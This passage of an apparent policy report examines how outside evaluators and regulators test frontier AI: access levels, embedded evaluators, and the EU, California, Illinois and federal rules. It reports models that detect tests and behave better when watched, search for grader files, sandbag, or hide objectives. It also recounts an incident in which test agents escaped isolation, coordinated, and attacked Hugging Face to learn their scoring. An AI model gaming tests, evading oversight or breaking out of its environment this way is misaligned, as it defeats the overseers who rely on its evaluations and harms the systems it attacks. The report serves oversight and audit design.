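| Reasoning traces and internals | Read the chain of thought, examine activations, compute stronger attacks | The model isn't behaving well only because it noticed the test |
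| Training records | Examine earlier versions, training data and rewards | Training did not reward deception |
| Staff and procedures | Interview employees, inspect systems in use, read incident reports | The company would notice misbehaviour and respond |

Evaluators who can only query a system can't tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter around it, which matters if someone steals the model and runs it without the filter.

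A model that refuses every question about making a toxin may not know the answers, or it may only have learned to refuse. Casper and colleagues cite research in which training on a few harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. If an evaluator trains a model this way and it still gives useless answers, that is much better evidence than a refusal that it doesn't know them. A railfree variant, which has its safeguards removed, like the one OpenAI gave METR, serves a similar purpose, but the evaluator has to trust that the developer removed the safeguards without damaging the ability.

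To illustrate the value of access to a model's internals, Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. An auditor who can only query the model can collect conversations and look for flattery. An auditor who can also see the model's activations can train a classifier to predict from them whether the user has claimed to be conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails, the model probably isn't adjusting its answers to the user's politics. But the classifier may also fail because it is poorly trained, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect.

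Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) makes the case for examining training itself. Apollo is mainly concerned with scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. It proposes three kinds of assessment:

- Tests of checkpoints, the versions of a model saved during training, might catch a bad tendency before the model learns to hide it.
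- Inspections of training data could show whether the developer accidentally rewarded that tendency.
- Reviews of the training process would cover what the developer did each time something went wrong.

Evaluators need the process reviews because a series of reasonable fixes can produce a misleading result. Suppose a developer finds 20 separate problems during training, and each fix has a 90% chance of removing the problem and a 10% chance of only hiding it from the tests. The final model passes all 20 tests, but there is an 88% chance (1 − 0.9^20) that at least one problem is only hidden. An evaluator with a list of the fixes would know which problems to check for.

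Apollo itself hopes to assess models during training, and it says it is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to detect then than afterwards. But it has a good answer to the complaint that outside testing delays releases, because evaluators can examine a training run while it is still going on.

Simple queries have advantages too. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that they are the minimum an auditor needs, because they provide concrete evidence about the actual system. They also work on any kind of model and carry less risk than deeper access. The paper adds that the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice, though this is true only if the system responds to auditors as it does to other users.

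### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use, which may lead it to behave differently when tested. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model that has this ability and can deceive could look harmless in testing and then act otherwise. Chen, Ghersengorin and Conitzer (2025) argue more generally that tests must account for systems that understand their circumstances and reason strategically.

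A simple case shows how far outputs alone can mislead. Suppose a model misbehaves at rate p when it thinks a situation is real, recognises a share q of tests, and always behaves well in the tests it recognises. The measured rate is then

p × (1 − q)

If p is 10% and q is 20%, the evaluator measures 8%, which is close enough for most purposes. If p is still 10% but q is 95%, the evaluator measures 0.5%, a twentieth of the true rate.

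*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, November 2025) reported evaluation awareness rates of 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for experimental models trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results. Some models searched for files such as "grader.py" during tests. These rates are a year old and depend heavily on the tests. Apollo Research, which Hobbhahn runs, reported in March 2025 that Sonnet 3.7 "often" recognized alignment evaluations. In July 2026, Apollo found that the reinforcement learning that developers apply to production models increases reward-seeking, the tendency to do whatever a model predicts its grader will reward.

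Evaluators who can read a model's reasoning can partly correct the measured rate. In the example with 20% awareness, the model would recognise the test in about 20 of 100 runs and misbehave in 8 of the other 80. If it wrote down its suspicions, an evaluator could set those 20 runs aside and recover the true rate of 8/80, or 10%. This correction misses any runs in which the model recognises the test without mentioning it.

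Researchers get better evidence by changing models' awareness of being tested. Hobbhahn reports that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed this awareness and decreased when they added it. So at least some of the good behaviour in ordinary tests depended on the models knowing they were being tested.

*Evaluation Awareness*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, points out that much of what we know about sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) comes from reading models' reasoning. It warns that competition may push developers towards models whose reasoning people can't read. Evaluators would then lose this evidence even if developers shared everything they had.

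### Comparing access levels on one model

Casper and colleagues base their argument on what each technique makes possible, not on an experiment that gave auditors different access to the same system. Anthropic ran such an experiment in 2025, which Marks, Treutlein and colleagues describe in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. The researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with the model's weights and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only query the model, did not.

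This is direct but limited evidence that access changes what evaluators find. Even if access made no difference, a single failure among four teams would fall on the restricted team a quarter of the time. The researchers had also planted the objective, and an objective that arises by accident may leave fewer traces in the training data. A larger experiment could give many teams the same model and assign their access at random. Including some models with nothing to find would also show whether deeper access produces more false alarms.

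### What four companies shared with METR

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, is the broadest use of deep access so far. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. They also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and the pace of progress. METR assessed the companies rather than individual models because much of the risk from a company's internal use of AI depends on its practices.

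METR concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment" (a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission), but could not have made it very hard to stop.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that deep access made it possible to state a limit on the risk without the caveats earlier projects needed. METR drew on incidents that companies reported to it privately, as well as public reports and its own tests. It gave little weight to propensity benchmarks or artificial demonstrations of misbehaviour. An evaluator without the private reports would have had to rely more on those weaker sources.

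The companies could not veto the public report, an improvement on some of METR's earlier agreements. However, they could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. A company could also leave the project unannounced at any point before it approved its information for publication. All four named companies stayed, but readers can't tell whether a fifth joined and then left, which a company with alarming results would have had the most reason to do.

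METR disclosed how its relationships with the companies affected the work. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. Readers can learn a good deal from the report about whether risks are serious across the industry, but it offers a regulator little help in deciding which company to inspect first.

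### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated. In August, METR reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how OpenAI would score the evaluation. Hugging Face could detect the intrusion from its own side, but investigators needed the agents' records to find out why it happened.

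The investigators' access was still limited. They worked at OpenAI for six days and could not query the model involved or directly access data from the relevant infrastructure, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). They had so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) adds that the investigators changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone after comments from the company, though they said that, apart from the exclusions they identified, they had omitted nothing relevant to their conclusions.

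Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of the model could not have caught this incident, which arose much earlier in development. Outside evaluators have often received a model shortly before its public release, when the company may already have been using it internally for some time. Many risks also depend on the controls around a model, such as whether monitoring covers every place where the company uses it, and even a perfect test of the final model would reveal nothing about those controls.

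Evaluators inside OpenAI might not have prevented the break-in, though the point about timing is hard to dispute. METR had examined OpenAI's internal models and practices only a few months earlier. It rightly expected the danger from internal agents to grow quickly, but it did not forecast this attack. OpenAI may also have changed its models and test environments between March and July. That is a good argument for the continuous assessments that Charnock and colleagues recommend, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes.

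### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer with access close to an employee's. METR tried this at Anthropic in March 2026, placing one staff member there for three weeks. In September, after the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic's Dario Amodei committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators on an ongoing basis. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised outsiders "employee-like access".

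By early October, OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating over who would control the resulting reports. Radar Digital, summarising a Reuters investigation, says that as of October 5 both companies were still seeking strict editorial restrictions. OpenAI denied that it wanted to approve whole reports and said it only removed confidential information. Anthropic said that its existing evaluators controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new organisations while establishing a partnership with them. Evaluators with few ties to Anthropic may therefore have less control over what they publish than its established partners do.

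Even an established evaluator's control has limits, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's autumn assessment showed.

On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Apollo and Transluce have described their terms in some detail. The table draws on Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and statements by Apollo and OpenAI quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

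| Term | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Whether models try to undermine their developer's control | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking |
| Length | Four months, with a team of six | Six weeks from early December |
| Material | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents |
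| What OpenAI may ask to redact | Confidential information, including evidence for conclusions | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What the evaluator can't publish | Information from talks with employees, unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently | Any results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| What the evaluator can say about the limits | How redactions and refused confirmations affect its conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI declined, and how this affected its conclusions |

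Goodfire, which specialises in analysing model internals, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. It will set its own priorities within the agreed access. The two organisations also have a preliminary agreement for a separate assessment of monitoring.

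These terms partly settle whether OpenAI can suppress findings it dislikes. Apollo says that OpenAI may not request a redaction "simply because a finding is unfavorable". But an unfavourable finding can stay private for other reasons. Transluce could not publish a finding that an internal model was deceiving its testers, although the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would receive the unredacted report. If an employee told Apollo about a serious failure and OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo would need independent evidence before publishing the details.

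These arrangements fall short of the access Altman promised, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

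By December 4, Apollo itself was objecting to the limits on its access. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quotes Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, as saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Apollo could complain publicly because it had negotiated the right to explain the limits of its work. An evaluator without that right might have had to publish a narrow result and let readers assume it was broad.

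### Access and evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to ensure that evaluators' new access leads to useful results. To illustrate the distinction in its title, suppose an evaluator reads 3,000 randomly chosen records of a company's AI agents at work and finds no attempt to undermine the company's controls. As with a clean red-teaming result, this rules out only rates above about 0.1%, so there could still be about 1,000 attempts per million tasks. If the company chose the records, the evaluator can't calculate even that limit.

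Access can also show that good evidence doesn't exist, as it did with Anthropic's survey of 16 employees. That survey could not have strongly supported the company's conclusion, even with further access to the responses.

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four specific claims that a developer should be able to defend: training did not encourage the model to undermine its developer, strong tests find no such tendency, the model never attempted it during internal use, and the company would detect reasoning that pointed towards it. *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), also from Apollo, proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify such claims and publish the results.

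This is better than asking them to look around and report their impressions, because evaluators can say in advance which records would count against each claim. But the third claim is that something never happened, which no sample of records can prove. A developer could more reasonably claim that the rate is below a stated limit, and an evaluator could then work out how many records to read. Evaluators would also need freedom to investigate matters outside the listed claims, since METR's most useful discoveries at Anthropic came partly from asking about assumptions the company had not examined.

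### Security and dependence

Developers have a legitimate reason to limit access, because every outsider who can reach a model's weights is another possible route for theft. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) discuss the safeguards that deeper remote testing needs. Evaluators also have secrets to protect. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that developers who see an evaluator's private test questions could compromise the test.

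Working on site can be safer than remote access, because evaluators can use the developer's computers and the weights never leave the building. Apollo distinguishes information that is valuable only in bulk, such as training data, from secrets that someone could pass on in a sentence, such as a training method. Limiting how much data leaves the company's network helps protect the first kind, but an evaluator could still remember a method and disclose it. Confidentiality agreements and waiting periods before evaluators join a competitor would reduce this risk. In the United States, some senior bank examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they have supervised. Casper and colleagues also note that AI companies already accept a similar risk from employees, whom competitors regularly try to recruit.

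Developers could misuse these precautions to hide bad news. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend that developers have only a narrow right to redact, give reasons when they refuse access, and allow evaluators to publish detailed reports at least every three months. Serious concerns that a developer doesn't resolve would go to its board or a similar body and, if that failed, to a government agency.

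Embedded evaluators may also come to depend on their hosts. METR admitted to holding back some unflattering claims in a project where it did not even work inside most of the companies. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks companies to use several evaluators and let them explain where their conclusions differ. It also says that evaluators should have no other significant business with the company. Accenture appears not to meet this condition, since it is the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool.

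Having several evaluators would help most if their subjects overlapped. OpenAI has given its four assessors mostly different subjects, so together they cover more, but a second team will be able to check few of their findings. Outsiders can check a result from inside OpenAI only if OpenAI has admitted them as evaluators and gives them the same records, whereas anyone can repeat a test that uses ordinary queries to a public model.

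## What regulators require and could require

A law could give every evaluator the right to say publicly how limits on access affect its work, a right Apollo negotiated with OpenAI. It could also specify which tests a developer runs, who runs them and who pays. Current laws do little of this. Most require developers to publish something about their evaluations but leave the evaluations themselves to the developers.

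### What the law requires now

| Law | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, and its code of practice | State-of-the-art testing, including red teaming; under the code, usually an outside evaluator and some access | Which tests to run |
| California SB 53 | Disclosure only | Tests, evaluators and access |
| California SB 813 | Criteria for approving evaluators, due by 2028 | Whether anyone hires one, and which tests they use |
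| Illinois SB 315 | A yearly outside audit from 2028, with access to the necessary material | Who the auditor is, and which tests the developer runs |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Risk standards and a pool of up to five evaluators | Whether a company takes part |

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses this risk. Developers must evaluate these models with standardised, state-of-the-art protocols and tools, and must carry out and document red teaming, but the Act doesn't name a test. Developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which also requires them to bring in qualified independent evaluators unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or they searched early and found nobody suitable. The pool of outside evaluators is small, so developers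 may be able to use the second exception quite often.

California's SB 53 is a disclosure law. According to the official digest reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), it requires large developers to write, implement and publish a framework for managing risk. They must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved, but the law doesn't require them to use any. Advocates had wanted mandatory audits in the California and New York laws, but MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that the provision was dropped from both.

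SB 813, which California's governor signed in September 2026, concerns independent verification organisations (IVOs), outside bodies that a government approves to check AI systems. A state agency must publish the approval criteria by 2028. Developers do not have to hire an IVO. Applicants for approval propose their own benchmarks and methods, so two approved IVOs could test the same model in different ways and reach opposite verdicts.

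Under earlier drafts of SB 813, a court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless someone proved otherwise (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). The final law makes an audit relevant in court but not conclusive. This gives developers less reason to pay for verification, but also less reason to look for a lenient verifier. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors.

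*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a Connecticut pilot in which the state approves up to five IVOs to assess AI systems against risk standards that the state sets. Taking part is voluntary, but a company that passes can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. Because all the IVOs use the same standards, their verdicts should be easier to compare than those under SB 813.

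### The Illinois audit

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers. Its governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, and the audits begin in 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law firm Cooley (2026) suggests that the law may begin a phase of regulation in which outsiders verify what developers disclose.

The engrossed bill, a version from before final passage, applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations (Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). Each company must hire an auditor every year. The company and the auditor can't have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets all materials reasonably necessary for the work, but the company can require the auditor to read them on company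 premises and can restrict note-taking.

The developer then publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report. State officials also receive a redacted copy, though the bill's secrecy rules suggest they may sometimes hold the full report. A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue.

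These terms deal with access better than most voluntary agreements do, but the audit is narrower than it sounds. DLA Piper (2026) confirms that the signed act calls for an audit of compliance with the section on frontier AI frameworks, and the developer writes its own framework. If a framework promised a staff survey like the one Anthropic used for Opus 4.6, an auditor could confirm that the survey took place without judging whether it supported the conclusion. METR's review was more useful because METR did make that judgement.

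Timing is also a problem because a leading laboratory releases a model about every two months on average, according to Kalkar and colleagues. A yearly audit would therefore cover around six models, some of them months after release.

### Federal proposals in December 2026

Congress has three serious bills on frontier AI before it and has passed none of them. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared them on December 4. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in who does the testing:

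- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external use. Models would have to meet safety standards set by the government.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model and would rely on IVOs for the testing.
- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would also rely on IVOs, but sets no binding federal safety standards.

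SAFE therefore specifies the evaluator and the standard, and implies deep access. MONITOR and FRONTIER specify the type of evaluator. Most of SAFE's measures would start 18 months after it passed, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would start in July 2028, six months after the Illinois audits begin.

The bills wouldn't override stronger state laws. An earlier discussion draft, the Great American AI Act of June 2026, would have blocked state laws on AI model development for three years, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains.

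The White House has a voluntary accord with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. Mascellino (2026) reported in September, in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. On December 3, the parties gave the companies until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. Control standards and board reviews follow in January, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The accord is not binding (Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026)). It may produce audits a year before Illinois does, but the companies will hire the auditors themselves.

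### One claim and two tests

An invented case shows how much the form of regulation matters. A regulator wants to know which of two test results to believe. A developer reports that its model gave harmful answers to 20 of 2,000 requests for help with weapons, or 1%. A university team put 500 such requests to the same model and reports 60 harmful answers, or 12%.

Under a disclosure law, the regulator receives the developer's framework and a summary of its risk assessment, which may include the 1% figure. The regulator can also read the university's paper. But the summary doesn't have to include the requests, the settings or the scoring instructions. Without them, the regulator can't tell whether the figures conflict, so it will probably trust whichever party it already trusted.

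Now suppose the regulator has a common reference test of 1,000 requests, half of which contain a known jailbreak. The scorer counts an answer as harmful only if it gives usable instructions. The developer and the university both run the test and get about 5.6%. The regulator can compare this figure with other developers' results and check it against a limit. But it still doesn't know where the 1% and the 12% came from, or how often the model gives harmful answers in ordinary use, where far fewer than half of requests contain a jailbreak.

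An auditor with access to the developer's records can see that half of the university's requests contained jailbreaks and none of the developer's did. The university also counted every answer that wasn't a refusal, while the developer counted only usable instructions. So the auditor rescores the university's 500 answers by the developer's rule.

| University's requests | Harmful by the university's rule | Harmful by the developer's rule |
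|---|---|---|
| 250 plain requests | 10 (4%) | 3 (1.2%) |
| 250 requests with a jailbreak | 50 (20%) | 25 (10%) |
| All 500 | 60 (12%) | 28 (5.6%) |

Changing the scoring rule lowers the rate from 12% to 5.6%, and leaving out the jailbreaks lowers it to 1.2%. With only three harmful answers in 250, the difference between 1.2% and the developer's 1% could easily be due to chance. The auditor can report that the developer's claim is right for people who ask plainly, but that a known jailbreak raises the rate about tenfold. The records might also contain an internal test with jailbreaks that the developer left out of its summary.

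An Illinois-style audit might not get this far. If the developer's framework didn't mention jailbreaks, the auditor could find that the developer had complied with it. But the section of the engrossed bill that the auditor checks also bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which gives a conscientious auditor grounds to examine the 1% claim. The auditor would not have those grounds if the harmful answers had been about self-harm instead of weapons.

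### What each option would change

| Option | Disagreement it would reduce | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full reporting of test procedures | Unexplained differences in prompts, settings and scorers | Can expose test items |
| Common reference tests | Differences in procedure between evaluators | Developers can train for them |
| Two independent methods for a major claim | Conclusions that depend on one method | Higher cost and more false alarms |
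| Mandatory audits | Unequal access and selective reporting | The developer may choose the auditor |
| A common fund with assigned auditors | Auditors' interest in pleasing clients | Needs new institutions |
| Legal protection for outside researchers | Findings that stay private because researchers fear the developer | Gives no access to internal records |
| Government testing | Commercial interests and unequal access | Limited capacity and political interests |

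#### Reporting and common tests

Full reporting is the option that requires the least work, because a developer already has its prompts, scoring instructions, settings and number of attempts, and would only have to hand them over. In the invented case, the regulator could have worked out most of the auditor's table from these without an audit. A regulator can learn very little from a rate reported without its scorer, because the choice of scorer alone can decide whether a model passes.

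Publishing everything would let developers train on the test items and attackers copy the successful jailbreaks. A regulator could avoid most of this by receiving the items in confidence and publishing only the scoring rule and a few examples. Reporting also doesn't stop an evaluator from changing the plan after seeing the results. Kalkar and colleagues propose that evaluators record their questions, methods and required evidence before testing, then report planned and exploratory findings separately.

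Common reference tests go further by having every evaluator use the same procedure. They suit questions such as which of ten models complies most often with a given kind of request. But two evaluators who run the same test can agree even if the test is bad.

A mandated test also gives every developer a reason to train for it. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 5% of the requests in a public test and 5% of similar requests that the regulator keeps secret. The developer trains on the public requests, and the rates fall to 0.5% and 4%. A regulator with only the public test would see a 90% reduction, when the real reduction is 20%. With both tests, and 1,000 requests in each, it would count 5 harmful answers on the public test and 40 on the secret one, a difference too large to be chance. The regulator would need to replace the secret requests regularly, since developers could learn them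 from repeated testing. A secret test is also harder for outsiders to criticise, so an independent panel would have to check it.

#### Two methods

None of the American laws described here requires two evaluation methods. A regulator could, for example, require a developer that claims a low rate of harmful answers to support the claim with both a benchmark and red teaming by a separate team. This requirement would have exposed the problem in the invented case immediately.

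Requiring a model to pass a second test adds expense and causes more safe models to fail. Suppose each method wrongly fails 10% of safe models and wrongly passes 20% of unsafe ones, and their errors are independent. If a model must pass both, 19% of safe models fail (1 − 0.9²), but only 4% of unsafe ones pass (0.2²). This trade is worth making when testing for weapons risks, but not for minor faults. If both methods use the same automated judge, their errors won't be independent, and most of the benefit may disappear.

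The regulator must also decide in advance how to interpret disagreements between evaluations. Red teaming should usually find more failures than a benchmark does, so the two results need separate limits.

#### Audits and who pays for them

Of these options, only audits and government testing can show what a developer left out. Supporters of independent verification organisations (IVOs) want private bodies to do this work. Andrew Freedman, chief executive of Fathom, which promotes IVOs, argues in a press release on Capitol Releases for a competitive market of verifiers accountable for real-world outcomes. His reason is that fixed rules can't keep up with the technology.

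Competition helps only if verifiers compete on accuracy. Kalkar and colleagues point to the credit rating agencies that banks paid before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank that couldn't get a top rating from one agency went to another, so lenient agencies won business. Legal liability might make verifiers more careful, but the Great American AI Act would have protected IVOs from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. That would have removed much of the accountability that Freedman's argument depends on.

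The alternative is a common fund. Under the proposal by Kalkar and colleagues, the law would require companies to pay into the fund, and an administrator the companies don't control would assign and pay the auditors. A company could object to an auditor because of a documented conflict of interest or lack of expertise, but couldn't choose a replacement. Part of the fund would pay for repeat tests that neither the companies nor the original auditor could veto. A separate oversight body would check some audits at random. If it checked one in ten, an auditor who softened six reports a year would have a 47% chance (1 − 0.9⁶) of having at least one of them checked.

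The Gujarat experiment is good evidence that such a package can make auditors more honest. The payment arrangement has a precedent, since pharmaceutical companies in the United States already pay fees that fund the government's review of their drugs. Building the institutions would be harder. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that many of the bodies in their plan don't exist or have no mandate for this work, and that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps with the companies' own staff. Several of the organisations that Kalkar and colleagues belong to work on AI evaluation, and their proposal would create a good deal of work for evaluators.

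One of their smaller proposals, which would be easy to adopt, is to let auditors report "insufficient evidence" as a formal result, separate from a pass or a fail. Developers would then gain nothing by withholding records, as long as regulators didn't treat that result as a pass.

#### Outside researchers and governments

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) note in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* that researchers who test models without an invitation risk losing their accounts or facing legal threats. These risks can bias the published record, since a researcher who expects trouble may keep a damaging finding private or never look for it. The Illinois bill's protections apply to a developer's own employees who work on risk. The EU's code goes further and asks signatories not to retaliate against independent evaluators who test responsibly.

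Legal protection for researchers costs the state almost nothing, but a legislature would have to distinguish a researcher from an attacker who claims to be one. Conditions such as reporting a flaw to the developer before publishing it and not accessing other users' data would exclude most abuse. Protection would probably increase published disagreement at first, because more people would publish. That is an improvement if the findings were previously missing, though a regulator would have to sort careful tests from careless ones.

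Government testing gives evaluators legal authority and means the developer no longer pays them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that because there are only about five frontier laboratories, a government could test faster and more independently than a private industry built from scratch. It also warns that a requirement for testing before release is limited by the staff and tools of CAISI, the government's testing centre. If CAISI can't keep up, the government must either delay releases or let models through after shallow testing.

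Governments have their own interests, as CAISI's position inside the Commerce Department shows. Testing by several governments would help only if they work separately. Adan and colleagues examined three joint exercises by an international network of ten AI safety institutes and found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute wrote new tasks and translated test data for one exercise, but there is no record of it running a model. A joint report from ten institutes may therefore rest on the judgement of two or three of them about what counts as harm and how to score it.

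### Licences and incumbents

Rules that require a licence can protect the companies that already have one. Suppose the assessments needed for approval under a system like MONITOR's cost $5 million a year. That is 1% of revenue for a developer that earns $500 million and 0.01% for one that earns $50 billion. Delay may hurt a small developer even more, since it may have no other product to sell while it waits.

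Legislators can reduce this effect by exempting smaller companies, as Illinois does, or by giving them lighter duties. The original FRONTIER Act varied its requirements with the developer's size (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). But danger depends on what a model can do, and a company with little revenue may release a very capable model. A fairer solution is to apply the same safety limit to every model above a certain capability level and charge fees in proportion to revenue.

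Licensing evaluators carries a similar risk. If the criteria reward experience with frontier models, only the organisations that companies gave access to first will qualify. These organisations often share staff, methods and views about risk, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than it appears. Kalkar and colleagues propose setting aside part of the common fund for new entrants and approving evaluators only for particular kinds of work.

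### Systems the frontier laws miss

According to MultiState, the California, New York and Illinois laws cover only frontier models and the most severe harms. The engrossed Illinois bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The software that selected too few Black patients for extra care would have been far below the computing threshold, and its harm came from many separate decisions.

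Regulators could reasonably start with frontier models, because evaluators are scarce, catastrophic harm can't be undone, and existing rules already cover some everyday uses, such as hiring and lending. But Kalkar and colleagues warn that if regulators build the whole system around a few developers, evaluators will become good at answering developers' questions and remain poorly equipped to help a school or hospital. A school can't learn from a model's benchmark score whether a tutoring application built on that model helps its pupils.

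Testing every use is impossible, since most large organisations now use AI somewhere. Kalkar and colleagues suggest choosing which uses to test by how severe and how reversible the possible harm is. The same model might need an outside evaluation when an employer uses it to screen job applicants, but not when it is used to draft emails.

Evaluators of everyday systems would also need information from the original developer, because the user of a system often can't supply it. Michigan's unemployment agency, for example, relied on an outside company for data from the software it used to handle claims. When the state's auditor asked for records, the agency couldn't provide credible and complete data in time, which hampered later audits. A law that put duties only on the agency would not have solved this, because the company had the data.
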